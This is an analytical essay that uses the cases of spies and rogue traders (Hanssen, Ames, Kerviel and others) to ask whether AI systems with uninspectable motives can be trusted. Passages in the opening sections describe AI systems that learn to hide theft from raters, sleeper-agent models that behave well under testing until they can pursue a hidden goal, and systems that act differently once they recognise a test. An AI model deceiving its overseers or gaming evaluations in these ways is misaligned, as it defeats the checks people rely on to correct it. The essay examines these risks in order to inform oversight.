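# Insider betrayals, spies and rogue traders as evidence on trusting opaque people

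## Trusting people whose motives cannot be inspected

Robert Hanssen joined the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) in 1976 and spent most of his 25 years there in counterintelligence, working to catch and thwart foreign spies. He began selling secrets to Moscow in November 1979 and did so in three periods, separated by years, until the FBI arrested him in February 2001, two months before his mandatory retirement. He revealed the identities of dozens of people who were secretly helping the United States, at least three of whom were executed. His colleagues knew him as a married father of six who went to mass every day and spoke against Communism. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General wrote in *A Review of the FBI's Performance* (2003) that his life "appeared completely inconsistent with that of a spy".

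Every large institution, including banks, armies and intelligence services, gives passwords, money and authority to people whose motives it cannot inspect. A few of those people betray the institution, some for years before anyone notices. AI systems are now moving into similar positions. In *The Next Counterintelligence Problem Is Artificial*, Graves (2026) reports a forecast by the deputy director of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) that within a couple of years the agency would have AI co-workers helping to draft its key judgments. People who argue about whether to trust such systems often cite institutions' record of trusting people, and they draw opposite lessons from it.

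### Insiders and betrayal

An *insider* is a person or AI system with legitimate access to something an institution values. *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025), which applies the methods of staff vetting and monitoring to AI, uses the word more narrowly, for a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways. Martin and Mercer add that their definition fits AI if "person" is replaced with "entity". The wider sense is more useful for weighing evidence because it includes loyal staff.

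*Betrayal* is the deliberate use of that access against the interests or rules of the institution that granted it. A clerk who accidentally leaves a file on a train has been careless but has not betrayed the institution. "Deliberate" is harder to apply to AI systems. Martin and Mercer doubt that a language model means to deceive as a person does, and think that apparent calculated deceit may be a by-product of statistical prediction working on an ambiguous instruction. For an institution that has just lost its data, the difference matters mainly for predicting the next loss.

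An insider is *opaque* if others can infer the insider's motives from behaviour but cannot inspect them directly. Hanssen stayed opaque even after he confessed to spying. He told the Inspector General's team that he had broken off contact with Moscow in December 1991 out of growing guilt, after confessing to priests. The team was sceptical, noting that the Soviet Union was collapsing that month and that Hanssen knew of a new hunt for a mole. Either guilt or caution would have made him stop, so the fact that he stopped does not show whether he felt guilty.

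The *detection lag* is the time from the first act of betrayal to its discovery by the institution. For Hanssen it was about 21 years, from November 1979 to late 2000. According to Graves, evidence from a Russian source ended it. That source was an *independent channel*, a source of information about the insider that the insider cannot shape. Hanssen could influence what his supervisors thought of him and search the FBI's computer system for signs that it suspected him, but he had no such influence over what Moscow kept in its files.

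The known cases come from a larger group, the *denominator*, which also includes loyal people and betrayers whom nobody has found. For Hanssen it might be every FBI employee with comparable access in those two decades. The denominator is easy to forget because inspectors write reports on people like Hanssen, whose case filled 674 pages, and not on loyal employees. Without it nobody can work out the *base rate*, the share of the group that betrays.

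### Motives and behaviour

Martin and Mercer define trust as an intention to accept vulnerability, based on positive expectations of "the intentions or behaviour of another". Intentions and behaviour are different things, and much of the argument about opaque insiders depends on distinguishing them.

Philosophers usually contrast trust with mere reliance. People rely on alarm clocks, to use an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Trust*, but a broken clock only disappoints its owner and doesn't betray anyone. In an influential 1986 paper, Annette Baier argued that trusting people means counting on their goodwill, which is why people can feel betrayed when trust fails. *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* argues that later writers exaggerate her view, because she wrote "betrayed, or at least let down" and most of them omit the second half. Russell Hardin explained trustworthiness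 by self-interest instead. On his account, trustworthy people look after the other party's interests because they want the relationship to continue. Others leave motives out and say that trusting people means judging the risk of relying on them to be low.

The encyclopedia's objection to Hardin is useful here. It describes an employer who treats the women on his staff reasonably well because he wants to keep them near him to fantasise about. He is reliable, but the women would not call him trustworthy if they knew his motive, and his conduct towards them might never reveal it.

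Relying on someone means expecting them to do a certain thing under certain conditions. A shop can check whether a cashier's till balances while a camera is running by counting the money. Trusting the cashier's motives means holding a belief about why the till balances, which is useful because it helps predict what the cashier will do in conditions nobody has observed. A cashier who would not steal and a cashier who is afraid of the camera leave the same takings, but they behave differently when the camera breaks or somebody offers a bribe worth more than the job.

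Monitoring makes good behaviour more likely while it lasts, so it gives an employer firmer grounds for relying on an insider. But it also gives the insider a second reason to behave well, which makes any other motive harder to see. The Stanford entry suggests that, past some threshold, people trust others less the more they monitor them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* treats this as an open question. Either way, an employer who audits everything learns only how staff behave when they are audited.

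The same division applies in personnel security. Martin and Mercer cite a widely accepted model in which trustworthiness has four parts: benign intentions, integrity, competence and consistency. An employer can watch for competence and consistency directly but has to infer benign intentions, which are also the part Martin and Mercer find least clear-cut when they apply the model to AI.

### Why the motives of trained AI systems are hard to verify

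An AI system's "motive" can simply mean whatever inside it determines what it will do in new conditions, whether or not feelings are involved. But nobody writes this part of the system by hand. A developer starts with a network of adjustable numbers, has it produce answers or actions, scores them, and adjusts the numbers to make high-scoring output more likely, repeating this a vast number of times. The scores are based on what the system did, but each adjustment toward a high-scoring output also strengthens whatever internal tendency happened to produce it.

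One AI system might tend to do the task its users want done, while another tends to do whatever earns a high score. As long as the scorer can tell good work from bad, their output is the same and training favors neither. They behave differently when the scorer makes mistakes. *Accidentally teaching AI models to deceive us* gives the example of a system that learns to run a small business and is rated on how much money is in the bank account. If it steals some of the money and successfully hides the theft from the raters, they mark it as unusually successful, and training strengthens the tendency to deceive.

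*Misalignment* usually means that an AI system pursues goals its developers or users did not intend. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* restates the standard worry before answering it: no known procedure gives an AI system a specific goal, and there are theoretical reasons to expect training to leave it with a different one. A misaligned system that also understands its situation is more troubling. *AI Sleeper Agents* (2024) describes how such a system might know that admitting its goal in a laboratory test would get it shut down, and so behave perfectly in testing and through most of its working life, until it had an opportunity to act on that goal. Those tests would not distinguish it from a system with no hidden goal.

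*Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning* illustrates the problem with an eight-year-old who inherits a $1 trillion company and must hire an adult to run it, with no trusted adult to ask for advice. A candidate who means well and one who plans to loot the company can give the child identical answers.

AI has at least one advantage over people in this comparison. *Interpretability* research tries to work out what a system is computing from its internal activity, and Graves notes that developers can now turn some of that activity into ordinary language, whereas a human officer's mind cannot be inspected this way. She calls the result a partial translation and says it does not amount to reading a model's mind.

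### Two uses of the human record

An essay in Scientific American claimed that trust needs both predictability and ethical motivation, and that AI lacks them. It said that nobody can inspect a self-driving car's trillions of parameters to learn why it chose to hit a child or to swerve and risk its passengers. *Why Humans Can't Trust Humans* (2023) parodied the essay by replacing the machines with people. In the parody, the brain has trillions of parameters, and a human driver explains the choice afterwards with a rationalisation that only seems to support trust. The point is fair, and Martin and Mercer make it seriously when they observe that a person's explanation of a decision may be honest and still fail to describe what produced the decision.

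The argument from ordinary reliance is that institutions have never been able to inspect their staff's motives, but they delegate power to staff anyway, and this is often reasonable. Opacity alone is therefore not a sufficient reason to refuse power to an AI system. The argument answers only that one objection.

rohinmshah, in *rohinmshah's Shortform*, a discussion thread about safety work at Google DeepMind, gives the argument a managerial form. He thinks of handing research to AI systems much as he thinks of hiring. A new employee may be disruptive, or may produce work that looks good only because the manager is bad at judging it, and a sensible manager takes precautions and hires people all the same. He grants that the risks are more severe with AI. When another commenter listed the faults of current systems, he answered that human employees also fail staged moral tests, rehearse for interviews,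 flatter their seniors and mislead their managers, and that they are better at not getting caught. Institutions have imperfect remedies for all this, and he expects the remedies to work better on AI.

In the argument from long betrayals, the same record is a warning that good behaviour, even over a whole career, does not establish good motives. Hanssen's colleagues had years of evidence about him, and almost everything that reassured them was compatible with his being a spy. Graves argues from the cases of Hanssen and Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who also spied for Moscow, that an insider who understands how an institution checks its people can influence what those checks find. In RUSI's *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, Martin and Mercer write that the best human insiders may never be found and that AI insiders will be even harder to find. McCallum compares AI agents to rogue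 traders, who take positions their employers have not authorised and hide them, and expects companies to give the agents the same broad reach with little oversight.

DK, the commenter who had listed the faults, gave the warning as a story. A nonprofit takes on ten thousand copies of one worker, each thinking fifty times faster than anyone else. As far as the founder can tell, they do good work about 98 per cent of the time, and he takes comfort that they have never tried to oust him. His friends still worry that smarter recruits will cause trouble later, though they do not think the present staff are plotting. The good conduct of the present staff does not rule out that later trouble. rohinmshah largely agreed on this point, writing that the systems of the time were not capable enough for their behaviour to be much evidence for or against scheming.

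An example with invented numbers shows what each argument depends on. Suppose that 10 officers in every 10,000 betray their service, that a betrayer has a 70 per cent chance of keeping a *clean record* for ten years, meaning that no betrayal comes to light, and that loyal officers always keep one. After ten clean years, the chance that an officer is a betrayer has fallen only from 10 in 10,000 to about 7 in 10,000. Most of the reassurance comes from the low base rate, which was already there on the officer's first day, and the argument from ordinary reliance depends on a low base rate of this kind. If the service had known nothing about the base rate and had started at even odds, the same ten years would have reduced the chance of betrayal only to 41 per cent. The argument from long betrayals assumes that we are in this second position with a new kind of insider, which has no history from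 which to estimate a base rate.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Official inquiries examine one betrayal in depth. The Inspector General's team investigating Hanssen reviewed more than 368,000 pages and held over 200 interviews, although the public summary is only 31 pages long. But an inquiry starts with a betrayer who has been caught, so it cannot show how many colleagues with the same odd habits were loyal. Historians can use wartime records, now open on both sides, to compare what a service believed about its agents with what the agents were doing, though peacetime employers seldom face such conditions. Case databases reveal patterns that no single file contains, but they include only betrayers who were caught, who may differ from the rest (*selection bias*). Estimates of undetected cases are only as reliable as their assumptions. In experiments where people can cheat unseen,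 researchers know how many had the chance and can estimate what share cheated, but the stakes are usually small and no participant has spent twenty years earning a reputation. Researchers can test an AI system a thousand times and change one condition at a time, which nobody could do with Hanssen, but the scenario is artificial and the system may act differently if it recognises a test. AI incidents outside the laboratory avoid that problem, but they are still few, and outsiders often first hear of them from the company that built the system.

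## Inquiries into spies inside intelligence services

After the FBI arrested Hanssen, the Attorney General and a Senate committee asked the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General how the FBI had missed him for two decades. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence had conducted a similar inquiry into the CIA after Aldrich Ames was arrested seven years earlier, and published it as *An Assessment of the Aldrich H. Ames Espionage Case* (1994). In both cases investigators read internal files, interviewed colleagues and questioned the spy himself. They found many *warning signs*, meaning observations available before the spy was discovered that could have prompted an investigation, but hardly anyone had acted on them.

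### Robert Hanssen

Hanssen first sold secrets eight months after he moved to a counterintelligence squad in New York. The buyer was the GRU, Soviet military intelligence, which paid him at least $21,000. He told the GRU that one of its own people had long been working for the FBI. He stopped in the spring of 1981 because his wife found him reading a GRU message in the basement. By his own account he confessed to a priest, who absolved him and suggested giving the money to charity.

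In October 1985 Hanssen wrote to the KGB, the main Soviet intelligence service, under the name "Ramon Garcia". This second period of spying lasted until December 1991 and included his most damaging disclosures. He handed over thousands of pages of documents and dozens of computer disks, some of them on American strategy in a nuclear war, for three diamonds and at least $500,000 in cash. In 1993 he tried the GRU again, approaching one of its officers in a garage and telling him that he was an FBI agent. The officer refused his package, and Moscow, apparently suspecting an American trick, protested to Washington. The FBI opened an investigation, which Hanssen followed on the FBI's own computers, but did not identify him. He went back to the KGB's successor in 1999 and was still selling secrets when the FBI arrested him.

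The FBI did very little to check on Robert Hanssen during his 25 years there. It never gave him a polygraph (lie-detector) test or asked for a detailed statement of his finances. It reinvestigated his background once, in 1996, 17 years after he first sold secrets. The main investigators could not see his personnel file, security file or credit report. They mostly interviewed people whose names he had supplied, and they did not interview him. *A Review of the FBI's Progress in Responding to the Recommendations* (DOJ Office of the Inspector General, 2007) reports that the reinvestigation still raised questions about his finances and his contacts with a Russian defector, but nobody pursued them.

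From 1995 Hanssen worked at the State Department as an FBI liaison officer, with a few hours of duties a day and no supervision. In six years nobody wrote an evaluation of his work. From his desktop computer he ran thousands of searches on Automated Case Support, the FBI's system of electronic case files. He looked up sensitive spy cases, as well as his own name, his home address and the places where he exchanged packages with the Russians. The system could show who had searched for what, but the FBI reviewed those records only if somebody had alleged wrongdoing. The Inspector General thought Hanssen would have struggled to invent an innocent reason for the searches about himself.

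In August 1990, five years before that system existed, Hanssen's brother-in-law Mark Wauck, also an FBI agent, heard that Hanssen's wife had found $5,000 in unexplained cash in a dresser drawer. Wauck reported this and other suspicious incidents to a supervisor in Chicago. The two later gave very different accounts of the conversation, but the inspectors believed that Wauck had said enough to justify some follow-up. The supervisor dismissed the report, partly because no rule required anyone to pass such information on and the FBI had no office that collected it.

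Colleagues also knew that Hanssen was careless with secrets. In the late 1980s he disclosed sensitive information to a Soviet defector he was supposed to be questioning, and people in his unit quietly tried to restrict what he saw. A few years later he broke into colleagues' hard drives, grew nervous, and reported the break-in as a demonstration of poor computer security. His managers accepted this explanation. When FBI technicians found password-cracking software on his State Department machine, he said he had needed it to connect a colour printer. None of these incidents went into his personnel or security file.

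These breaches showed that the employee was unfit to handle sensitive information, though the Inspector General did not claim that they proved espionage, which is much harder to establish. The FBI could have revoked the employee's access for his conduct alone, without judging his loyalty.

### Why the Inspector General did not consider him a master spy

The Inspector General blamed long-standing faults in the FBI's counterintelligence and internal security, rather than Hanssen's skill, for the 21 years he went undetected. Hanssen set up an FBI camera on a site where he was exchanging packages with the GRU. He used an FBI telephone line and answering machine to communicate with the KGB. He put much of the KGB's cash in a savings account in his own name, at a bank one block from FBI headquarters, and he suggested that the KGB recruit his best friend.

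The inspectors were asked to review the FBI's performance, so they were likely to write more about its failings than about his abilities. But the blunders are real, and several would have exposed him if anyone had been looking. His case is therefore good evidence that an insider can go undetected for decades when checks are weak, though we can learn much less from it about how a careful insider would do against strong checks.

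He did take one important precaution. He hid his identity from the Russians, so a source in Moscow could not give away his name. In late 2000 the FBI nevertheless obtained information that identified him. According to widely published accounts, it bought material from the KGB's file that included a recording of his voice and a plastic bag with his fingerprints on it. The FBI then offered him a senior post at headquarters, where it could watch him more easily, and arrested him after he left a package for the Russians.

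Hanssen told questioners that he would never have spied if he had thought the risk of detection was very great, and that a serious financial disclosure programme would have deterred him most. A convicted spy's account of his own motives deserves some suspicion, but Hanssen's fits the timing of his break with Moscow in 1991.

### Aldrich Ames

Hanssen did not spend conspicuously. Ames earned less than $70,000 a year at the CIA but paid cash for a $540,000 house in Arlington, Virginia, and bought a new Jaguar. The KGB and its successor appear to have paid him about $2.5 million.

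Aldrich Ames had given the CIA reasons for concern before he sold any secrets. In 1973 he got so drunk at a Christmas party that security staff had to help him home. In 1976 he left a briefcase of classified papers on a subway train, and in 1980 he left top-secret communications equipment unsecured. In Mexico City he drank heavily and began a relationship with Rosario Casas, the cultural attaché at the Colombian embassy, which he did not report, although the rules required it. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, his supervisors there did not object when a former colleague asked for him at headquarters. In September 1983 he became chief of the counterintelligence branch for Soviet operations, with access to CIA cases involving Soviet intelligence officers worldwide. When he planned to marry Rosario, counterintelligence staff recommended moving him to a less sensitive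 job. The head of the directorate accepted the recommendation, but there is no record that anyone carried it out.

On 16 April 1985 Ames walked into the Soviet embassy in Washington and left an envelope asking for $50,000. He later described this as a one-time con to pay his debts, because he was offering the names of Soviets whom the CIA already believed to be *double agents*, who pretended to work for the CIA while working for the KGB. The KGB paid him in May. On 13 June, without being asked, he delivered between five and seven pounds of messages that identified more than ten of the most important CIA and FBI sources. He had carried them out of headquarters in plastic bags, knowing that the CIA no longer examined packages its employees took out.

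He admitted that he did this partly to get rid of the people inside the KGB who were best placed to expose him. These people were the CIA's independent channel, but his job gave him access to their identities. Such a channel protects an institution only if the insider does not know who the sources are.

Ames's job also gave him an excuse to meet Soviet officials. A manager had approved these contacts as a way to assess possible recruits, so his lunches with Sergey Chuvakhin looked like work. Chuvakhin was an embassy official who carried documents and money between Ames and the KGB. By July 1985 Ames had stopped filing proper reports on the lunches. The FBI knew they were continuing and asked the CIA for the missing reports two or three times, but it did not get them, and neither agency pressed the matter.

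To explain his money, Ames let colleagues believe that Rosario came from a rich Colombian family. The CIA's background check on her in 1984 had unintentionally helped him, because some of her friends said the same thing and the CIA did not check her finances in Colombia. He also split his cash into deposits of less than $10,000 to avoid the reports that banks must file on larger ones.

While Ames was posted to Rome from 1986 to 1989, one colleague knew that he and his wife, Rosario, had telephone bills of $5,000 a month, and another called his spending "blatantly excessive". The security officer raised Ames's spending and drinking with the senior CIA officer in Rome, but the story about Rosario's family seems to have settled the matter. One of Ames's subordinates searched the office database and concluded that Ames was not reporting all his contacts with the Russians, but did not tell any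 senior manager, and Ames's superiors extended his tour by a year.

The CIA gave Ames a polygraph test in May 1986. He reacted when asked whether a foreign intelligence service had ever tried to recruit him. Ames explained that he worked on Soviet operations, that a recent defector might have made him known to Moscow, and that he was worried about an approach in Rome. The examiner went through the questions again and passed him. FBI specialists who reviewed the charts in 1993 thought that nobody had resolved the first reaction, and they also saw signs of deception on questions about disclosing classified material. But Ames was already a suspect by then, which makes such signs easier to find. The test may still have had some deterrent value, since Ames told investigators that he might not have started spying if he had known that a polygraph was coming the next year.

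### How investigators reached Ames

The inquiry that led to Ames's arrest began with the loss of the sources he had betrayed. In the autumn of 1985 the CIA started to learn that the Soviets were arresting its best agents, and it eventually counted more than 20 compromised operations. For years its staff looked for explanations other than a spy. They tested whether the KGB was reading their communications. A senior official reviewed the lost cases and attributed each to its own problems. Many officers also doubted that the KGB would arrest so many agents at once if it had a spy inside the CIA, because the arrests would draw attention to the spy. This reasoning was sensible, and Ames's handlers agreed with it, telling him that they regretted the arrests but that the political leadership had felt it had little choice.

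Suspicion of Ames himself came from a colleague who had known the couple in Mexico City and knew that Rosario had not been rich there. By December 1990 his unexplained wealth was the subject of an internal CIA memorandum, which the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence later published. The financial check then moved slowly. In 1991 the CIA and FBI set up a joint unit to examine the losses of the mid-1980s. In 1992 one of its members compared the dates of Ames's lunches with Chuvakhin against his bank records and found that large cash deposits had followed the lunches.

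The joint unit's final report, in March 1993, listed Ames as one of 40 CIA employees with access to the lost operations but did not single him out, although the Inspector General thought the unit had compelling evidence against him. The FBI then investigated him directly, found more than $1.3 million that he could not have earned, and recovered incriminating papers from his rubbish. Some later accounts also credit a Russian source with helping. The FBI arrested him on 21 February 1994, almost nine years after he left the envelope at the embassy.

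### Two spies, the same victims

Mole hunters usually start by listing the cases that went wrong, working out who knew about each, and looking for a name that keeps appearing. This works well if one person betrayed every case, but it can mislead investigators if there were two spies. Suppose ten cases fail, and one spy knew about only the first seven while another knew about only the last seven. A loyal supervisor who knew about all ten would look like the best suspect.

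In 1985 the United States had at least three such spies at once. The third was Edward Lee Howard, a former CIA trainee whom the agency had dismissed in 1983 after a polygraph test. Information from a KGB defector exposed him in the late summer of 1985, and he fled the country in September. On 13 June, the day Ames handed over his list, the KGB had broken up a CIA meeting with a source whom both Ames and Howard betrayed. Howard's betrayal was a plausible explanation for that loss and some others. By the end of the year the CIA's Soviet division could see that he had never known about several of the arrested agents. Fewer than half of the compromised operations could plausibly have been his work, but separating those from the rest took time.

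Hanssen and Ames also both betrayed Sergey Motorin and Valeriy Martynov, two KGB officers who were the FBI's most valuable Soviet sources. Ames named them in June 1985 and Hanssen named them again in October, so the KGB had the same information from two people who did not know about each other. The Soviets executed both officers. Once the FBI had caught Ames, his betrayal was enough to explain their deaths, and nothing about them pointed to a second traitor.

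In late 1986 the FBI learned that Motorin and Martynov had been arrested, and it formed a six-person task force. The task force found that the FBI's document controls were too poor to establish who in the bureau had known about the two cases, so it investigated nobody. In September 1987 it reported no evidence of a Soviet spy in the FBI, although it had not explained how the KGB had identified the two men. Meanwhile, Hanssen gave the KGB an FBI analysis of possible Soviet penetrations.

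### What ended other long betrayals

Three other spies show how long suspicion can last without producing a case. Kim Philby spied for Moscow inside Britain's Secret Intelligence Service (MI6). Ana Montes and Victor Manuel Rocha spied for Cuba. Montes analyzed Cuban affairs at the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which serves the American military, and Rocha was an American diplomat who rose to ambassador.

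| Spy | Years active | Warning signs | What ended the spying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim Philby | 1934–1963; inside MI6 from 1940 | A Communist first wife; in 1945, Soviet capture of a would-be defector whose case he was handling; in 1951, the flight to Moscow of two fellow spies, one of them his lodger | New information from a KGB defector, and an old friend's report that he had tried to recruit her in the 1930s; MI6 confronted him and he fled |
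| Ana Montes | 1985–2001 at the DIA | A colleague's suspicions, which led to a security interview in 1996 | Intelligence about an unnamed Cuban agent, which a DIA investigator matched to her |
| Victor Manuel Rocha | 1981 or earlier to 2023; left the State Department in 2002 | A warning in 2006 that he was a Cuban agent, which a former CIA officer says he passed to the agency | Information received by the FBI, then meetings with an undercover agent who posed as a Cuban contact |

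Philby's case is unusual because much of MI6 already suspected him. He lost his post there in 1951, but nobody could prove anything. In 1955 the Foreign Secretary told Parliament he had no reason to conclude that Philby had betrayed his country, and MI6 later used him again in Beirut. Montes had been through a security interview and had passed a polygraph test. Both looked safer after these examinations, although the examiners had learned nothing that ruled out betrayal.

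In the cases of Hanssen, Ames, Howard, Philby, Montes and Rocha, the first lead came from a foreign source, a defector, intercepted or secret intelligence, an acquaintance, or the damage itself, and in each case not from routine monitoring. John Walker, a US Navy spy, fits this pattern too, because his former wife reported him. Some other spies came to light only after archives opened. One exception is Harold Nicholson, a CIA officer whom the FBI arrested in 1996, who came under suspicion after he did badly on routine polygraph tests.

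Six famous cases cannot show how often monitoring works. They are famous because the spies lasted so long, and an employee whom an audit exposes in the first month does not usually become the subject of a Senate inquiry. People whom monitoring deterred do not appear in the record at all. The FBI had also barely monitored Hanssen, since it kept records of his searches but nobody read them. The cases do show that routine information was useful once somebody had a reason to look at it. Ames's bank deposits, for example, went back seven years before anyone compared their dates with those of his lunches with a Soviet diplomat.

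### The cost of suspecting the wrong person

After Ames's arrest, the FBI knew there was another mole, who had reportedly done even more damage. It assumed the mole worked at the CIA and settled on an officer there. The Inspector General thought this choice was understandable given what the FBI knew at first. A long investigation produced no conclusive evidence against the officer, but the investigators became more convinced that he was the mole. Some of his behaviour was ambiguous, and they believed that an objective, scientific process had led them to him.

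The FBI sent the Justice Department a 70-page report that described Brian Kelley, a CIA officer, as a significant KGB mole and asked whether prosecutors could charge him. Several senior FBI managers privately had serious doubts about this conclusion, but the report did not reflect them. Prosecutors were still reviewing the report when the FBI identified Robert Hanssen as the mole. The CIA had put Kelley on leave for about a year and a half, and FBI agents had questioned members of his family. The FBI eventually exonerated him, and he later spoke publicly about what had happened.

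The mistake also protected Hanssen. The FBI did not open even a preliminary inquiry into any of its own employees as part of this search, although it had information suggesting that the mole might be one of them. In the spring of 1999, Hanssen found the investigation in the case-file system and learned the suspect's name within a day. He said he decided to warn the KGB to "save" the CIA man. The inspectors named this discovery and his debts as the two things that drove him to start spying again.

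An earlier hunt for a spy inside the CIA did wider damage. James Angleton, who had been a friend of Philby, ran the agency's counterintelligence for two decades, until 1974. In the 1960s a KGB defector, Anatoliy Golitsyn, persuaded him that Moscow had a spy inside the CIA. Angleton's staff and the agency's security office examined dozens of officers. Several lost promotions or their careers, and the hunt never established that any of them was a spy. The CIA also confined another defector, Yuri Nosenko, for more than three years because it suspected that the KGB had sent him. In 1980 Congress passed a law allowing the agency to compensate officers whose careers the hunt had wrongly damaged.

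By the mid-1980s CIA officers had become very reluctant to suspect one another, and one common explanation is the memory of that hunt. After reviews of the Howard case in 1986, the agency's director, William Casey, wrote that he was appalled by the operations directorate's refusal to accept even the possibility that one of its officers was spying for Moscow. Ames, an officer in the directorate, had by then been spying for Moscow for more than a year.

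Part of the difficulty is that betrayers are rare. If the invented service from earlier, with 10 betrayers among 10,000 officers, gave everyone a test that catches nine betrayers in ten and wrongly flags one loyal officer in twenty, it would flag 9 betrayers and about 500 loyal officers. After Ames's arrest, the FBI's own national security managers asked for random polygraph tests, but the Bureau's leaders refused, largely because they worried about false positives. But investigators can follow up a flag by checking bank records or computer searches before accusing anyone, and these checks clear most people without their ever knowing.

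### Reform at the FBI and the Aragoncillo case

The DOJ Office of the Inspector General made 21 recommendations in 2003 and reviewed the FBI's response to them in 2007. The FBI had made real progress on many. It had built up a security division, trained its staff and improved its cooperation with prosecutors. The number of people subject to random and periodic polygraph tests rose from 550 in 2001 to 18,384 in 2005.

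The FBI also still had no fully working central place to collect adverse information about employees, which it had needed to handle Wauck's warning in 1990. Security officers interviewing an employee for a background reinvestigation could prepare only from the questionnaire that the employee had filled in. In January 2005 the FBI had abandoned a planned replacement for the case-file system that Hanssen exploited, after it had already stopped training field offices on the old system. It had one instructor left for the old system.

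The inspectors also had a new case to study, that of Leandro Aragoncillo, a former Marine who had passed classified documents to Philippine officials while working on the Vice President's staff. He then applied to the FBI as an intelligence analyst. In his polygraph test in April 2004, he denied ever disclosing classified information to an unauthorised person, and the examiner found no sign of deception. He started work in New Jersey that July, and by September he was searching the case-file system for material on the Philippines.

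Aragoncillo's colleagues noticed quickly. In November an analyst walking past his desk saw the words "Philippines" and "corruption" highlighted on his screen, although his group worked on terrorism. She reported it to the security officer the same day, and said people had become more careful since the Hanssen case. According to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General, the security officer doubted there was a problem, because Aragoncillo's screen faced the room and he had probably seen more sensitive material at the White House. The officer later said Aragoncillo's record as a Marine might also have influenced him. He walked through the office a couple of times, saw nothing unusual, and did not consider checking the search records.

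In a telephone call in March 2005, immigration officials asked the FBI why Aragoncillo was intervening in the case of a former Philippine police official they had arrested. The security officer was on the call but did not connect it with the analyst's warning. FBI headquarters treated the matter as possible misconduct unrelated to security. The head of the New Jersey office learned about the warning only in June, and he recommended an audit. The first audit, in July, showed that Aragoncillo had been making searches outside his duties and had regularly looked up his own name, as Hanssen had. A second covered 11 weeks and found that he had downloaded or printed 106 documents unrelated to his work. The FBI opened an espionage investigation within days and arrested him in September.

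About ten months passed between Aragoncillo's first improper search at the FBI and the audit, compared with 21 years for Hanssen. That is an improvement, but two cases are too few to credit the reforms with much confidence, and Aragoncillo helped to expose himself by showing his FBI identification to immigration agents. The most encouraging part is that an analyst noticed something odd and reported it within hours. The FBI had persuaded its staff to report concerns before it had arranged for anyone to act on them. After the 2007 review, the DOJ Office of the Inspector General reported, the FBI agreed to set up a unit solely to find out whether it had a spy inside it. The inspectors had recommended such a unit four years earlier, and the FBI had refused.

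## Inquiries into rogue traders

Banks check their traders far more often than the FBI checked Hanssen. Staff outside the trading floor compare trades with the accounts, measure the risk and ask about anything that does not match. Rogue traders have still hidden enormous bets from these staff. Société Générale's *Mission Green* (2008) is one of the most detailed accounts of how this was done. In it, the French bank's own inspectors examined Jérôme Kerviel's trading from 2005 to January 2008.

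### How Kerviel hid his positions

Kerviel joined Société Générale in 2000 and worked in its middle office, which records and checks trades, before he became a trader. His desk sold warrants that let customers bet on shares and indices, and his main job was to offset the risk this created for the bank. Instead he bet on which way the market would move, mostly with futures on the German DAX index. A future is a contract to buy or sell at a fixed price on a later date. Traders put down only a deposit, so they can take very large positions with little cash.

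The desk's €125 million limit applied to its net position, meaning purchases minus sales. If a trader buys €49 billion of real futures and also enters €49 billion of false sales, the computer shows a net position of about zero. According to Société Générale, Kerviel's manager properly checked the net position against the limit, but that figure already included the false trades. He could have found them in the database of individual trades, which he did not consult.

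The inspectors counted 947 fictitious trades that covered real positions in this way. The counterparty to a fictitious trade, the firm supposedly on the other side, will not confirm it, so Kerviel chose kinds of trade that nobody would try to confirm for a while. About two-thirds of the 947 were futures with the counterparty marked "pending" or left blank, though the inspectors accepted that a few of the blanks might be honest mistakes. In many others the counterparty was Clickoptions, a subsidiary whose records the bank compared with its own only once a month. He also used trades with a start date weeks away, which banks normally confirm only a few days beforehand. He cancelled the trades before anyone checked them and entered new ones.

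These trades hid open positions, but Kerviel also had to hide what he made or lost when he closed one. To do this, he entered a purchase and a sale of the same quantity at different, false prices. The inspectors counted 115 transactions of this type. In one, he pretended to buy 2,266,500 SolarWorld shares at €63 and sell them at €53, which left him with no shares and a fictitious loss of about €22.7 million.

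In February 2007 the futures in one of his portfolios made €42.4 million. Fictitious trades, including a SolarWorld loss, reduced this by €44 million, and after some smaller items the portfolio's reported profit was just under €1 million. In March the futures lost €29.9 million, the SolarWorld loss reversed, and the reported profit was €1.4 million.

Kerviel's third method was to make temporary accounting entries that changed the computed value of his trades. Trading assistants used such entries to correct errors in the bank's valuation models, usually by tens or hundreds of thousands of euros, but the software let traders make them too. Controllers looked at the entries only at the end of the month. The inspectors found at least nine fraudulent entries, ranging from €63 million to almost €1.5 billion.

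He needed to hide profits as well as losses because nobody doing his job could have made so much. Even the €43 million he declared for 2007 was suspicious. He attributed €25 million of it to trading on the bank's own account, but the inspectors could trace only about €3 million of that to legitimate trades.

### From €10 million to €49 billion

In July 2005 Kerviel took a position of about €10 million in shares of the insurer Allianz. His manager noticed that he had held it overnight without covering it, and reprimanded him informally. The manager did not notice the fictitious trades, which began at around the same time. By August 2006 Kerviel's hidden positions in shares had reached about €140 million.

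This manager resigned in January 2007, and the desk had no direct supervisor until April. Its most senior trader signed off most of the monthly results, and in March Kerviel signed off the results of his own main trading account. By the end of that month, his hidden position in futures was more than €5 billion. The manager who took over in April had no specific knowledge of trading and told the inspectors that he trusted his traders to answer questions.

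The position passed €30 billion in July. Kerviel closed it in August, built another of €30 billion by the end of October, and closed that too. He finished the year with no position in index futures and a hidden profit of about €1.5 billion. Then, between 2 and 18 January 2008, he bought €49 billion of futures, nearly 400 times the desk's limit.

The futures were real, so they required deposits. Fimat, a broker owned by Société Générale, collected the deposits and sent the bank a daily statement broken down by account. From April 2007 Kerviel's account made up about a quarter of what his division owed to Fimat's Frankfurt office, and in early November as much as 60 per cent. The deposits were independent evidence of his trading, because he could not cancel a debt to the broker as he could a false trade. However, the staff who arranged the deposits dealt only with the total and never analysed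 the individual accounts. A monthly breakdown of the financing costs went to a manager five levels above Kerviel, but not to the two managers directly above him.

### The 74 alerts

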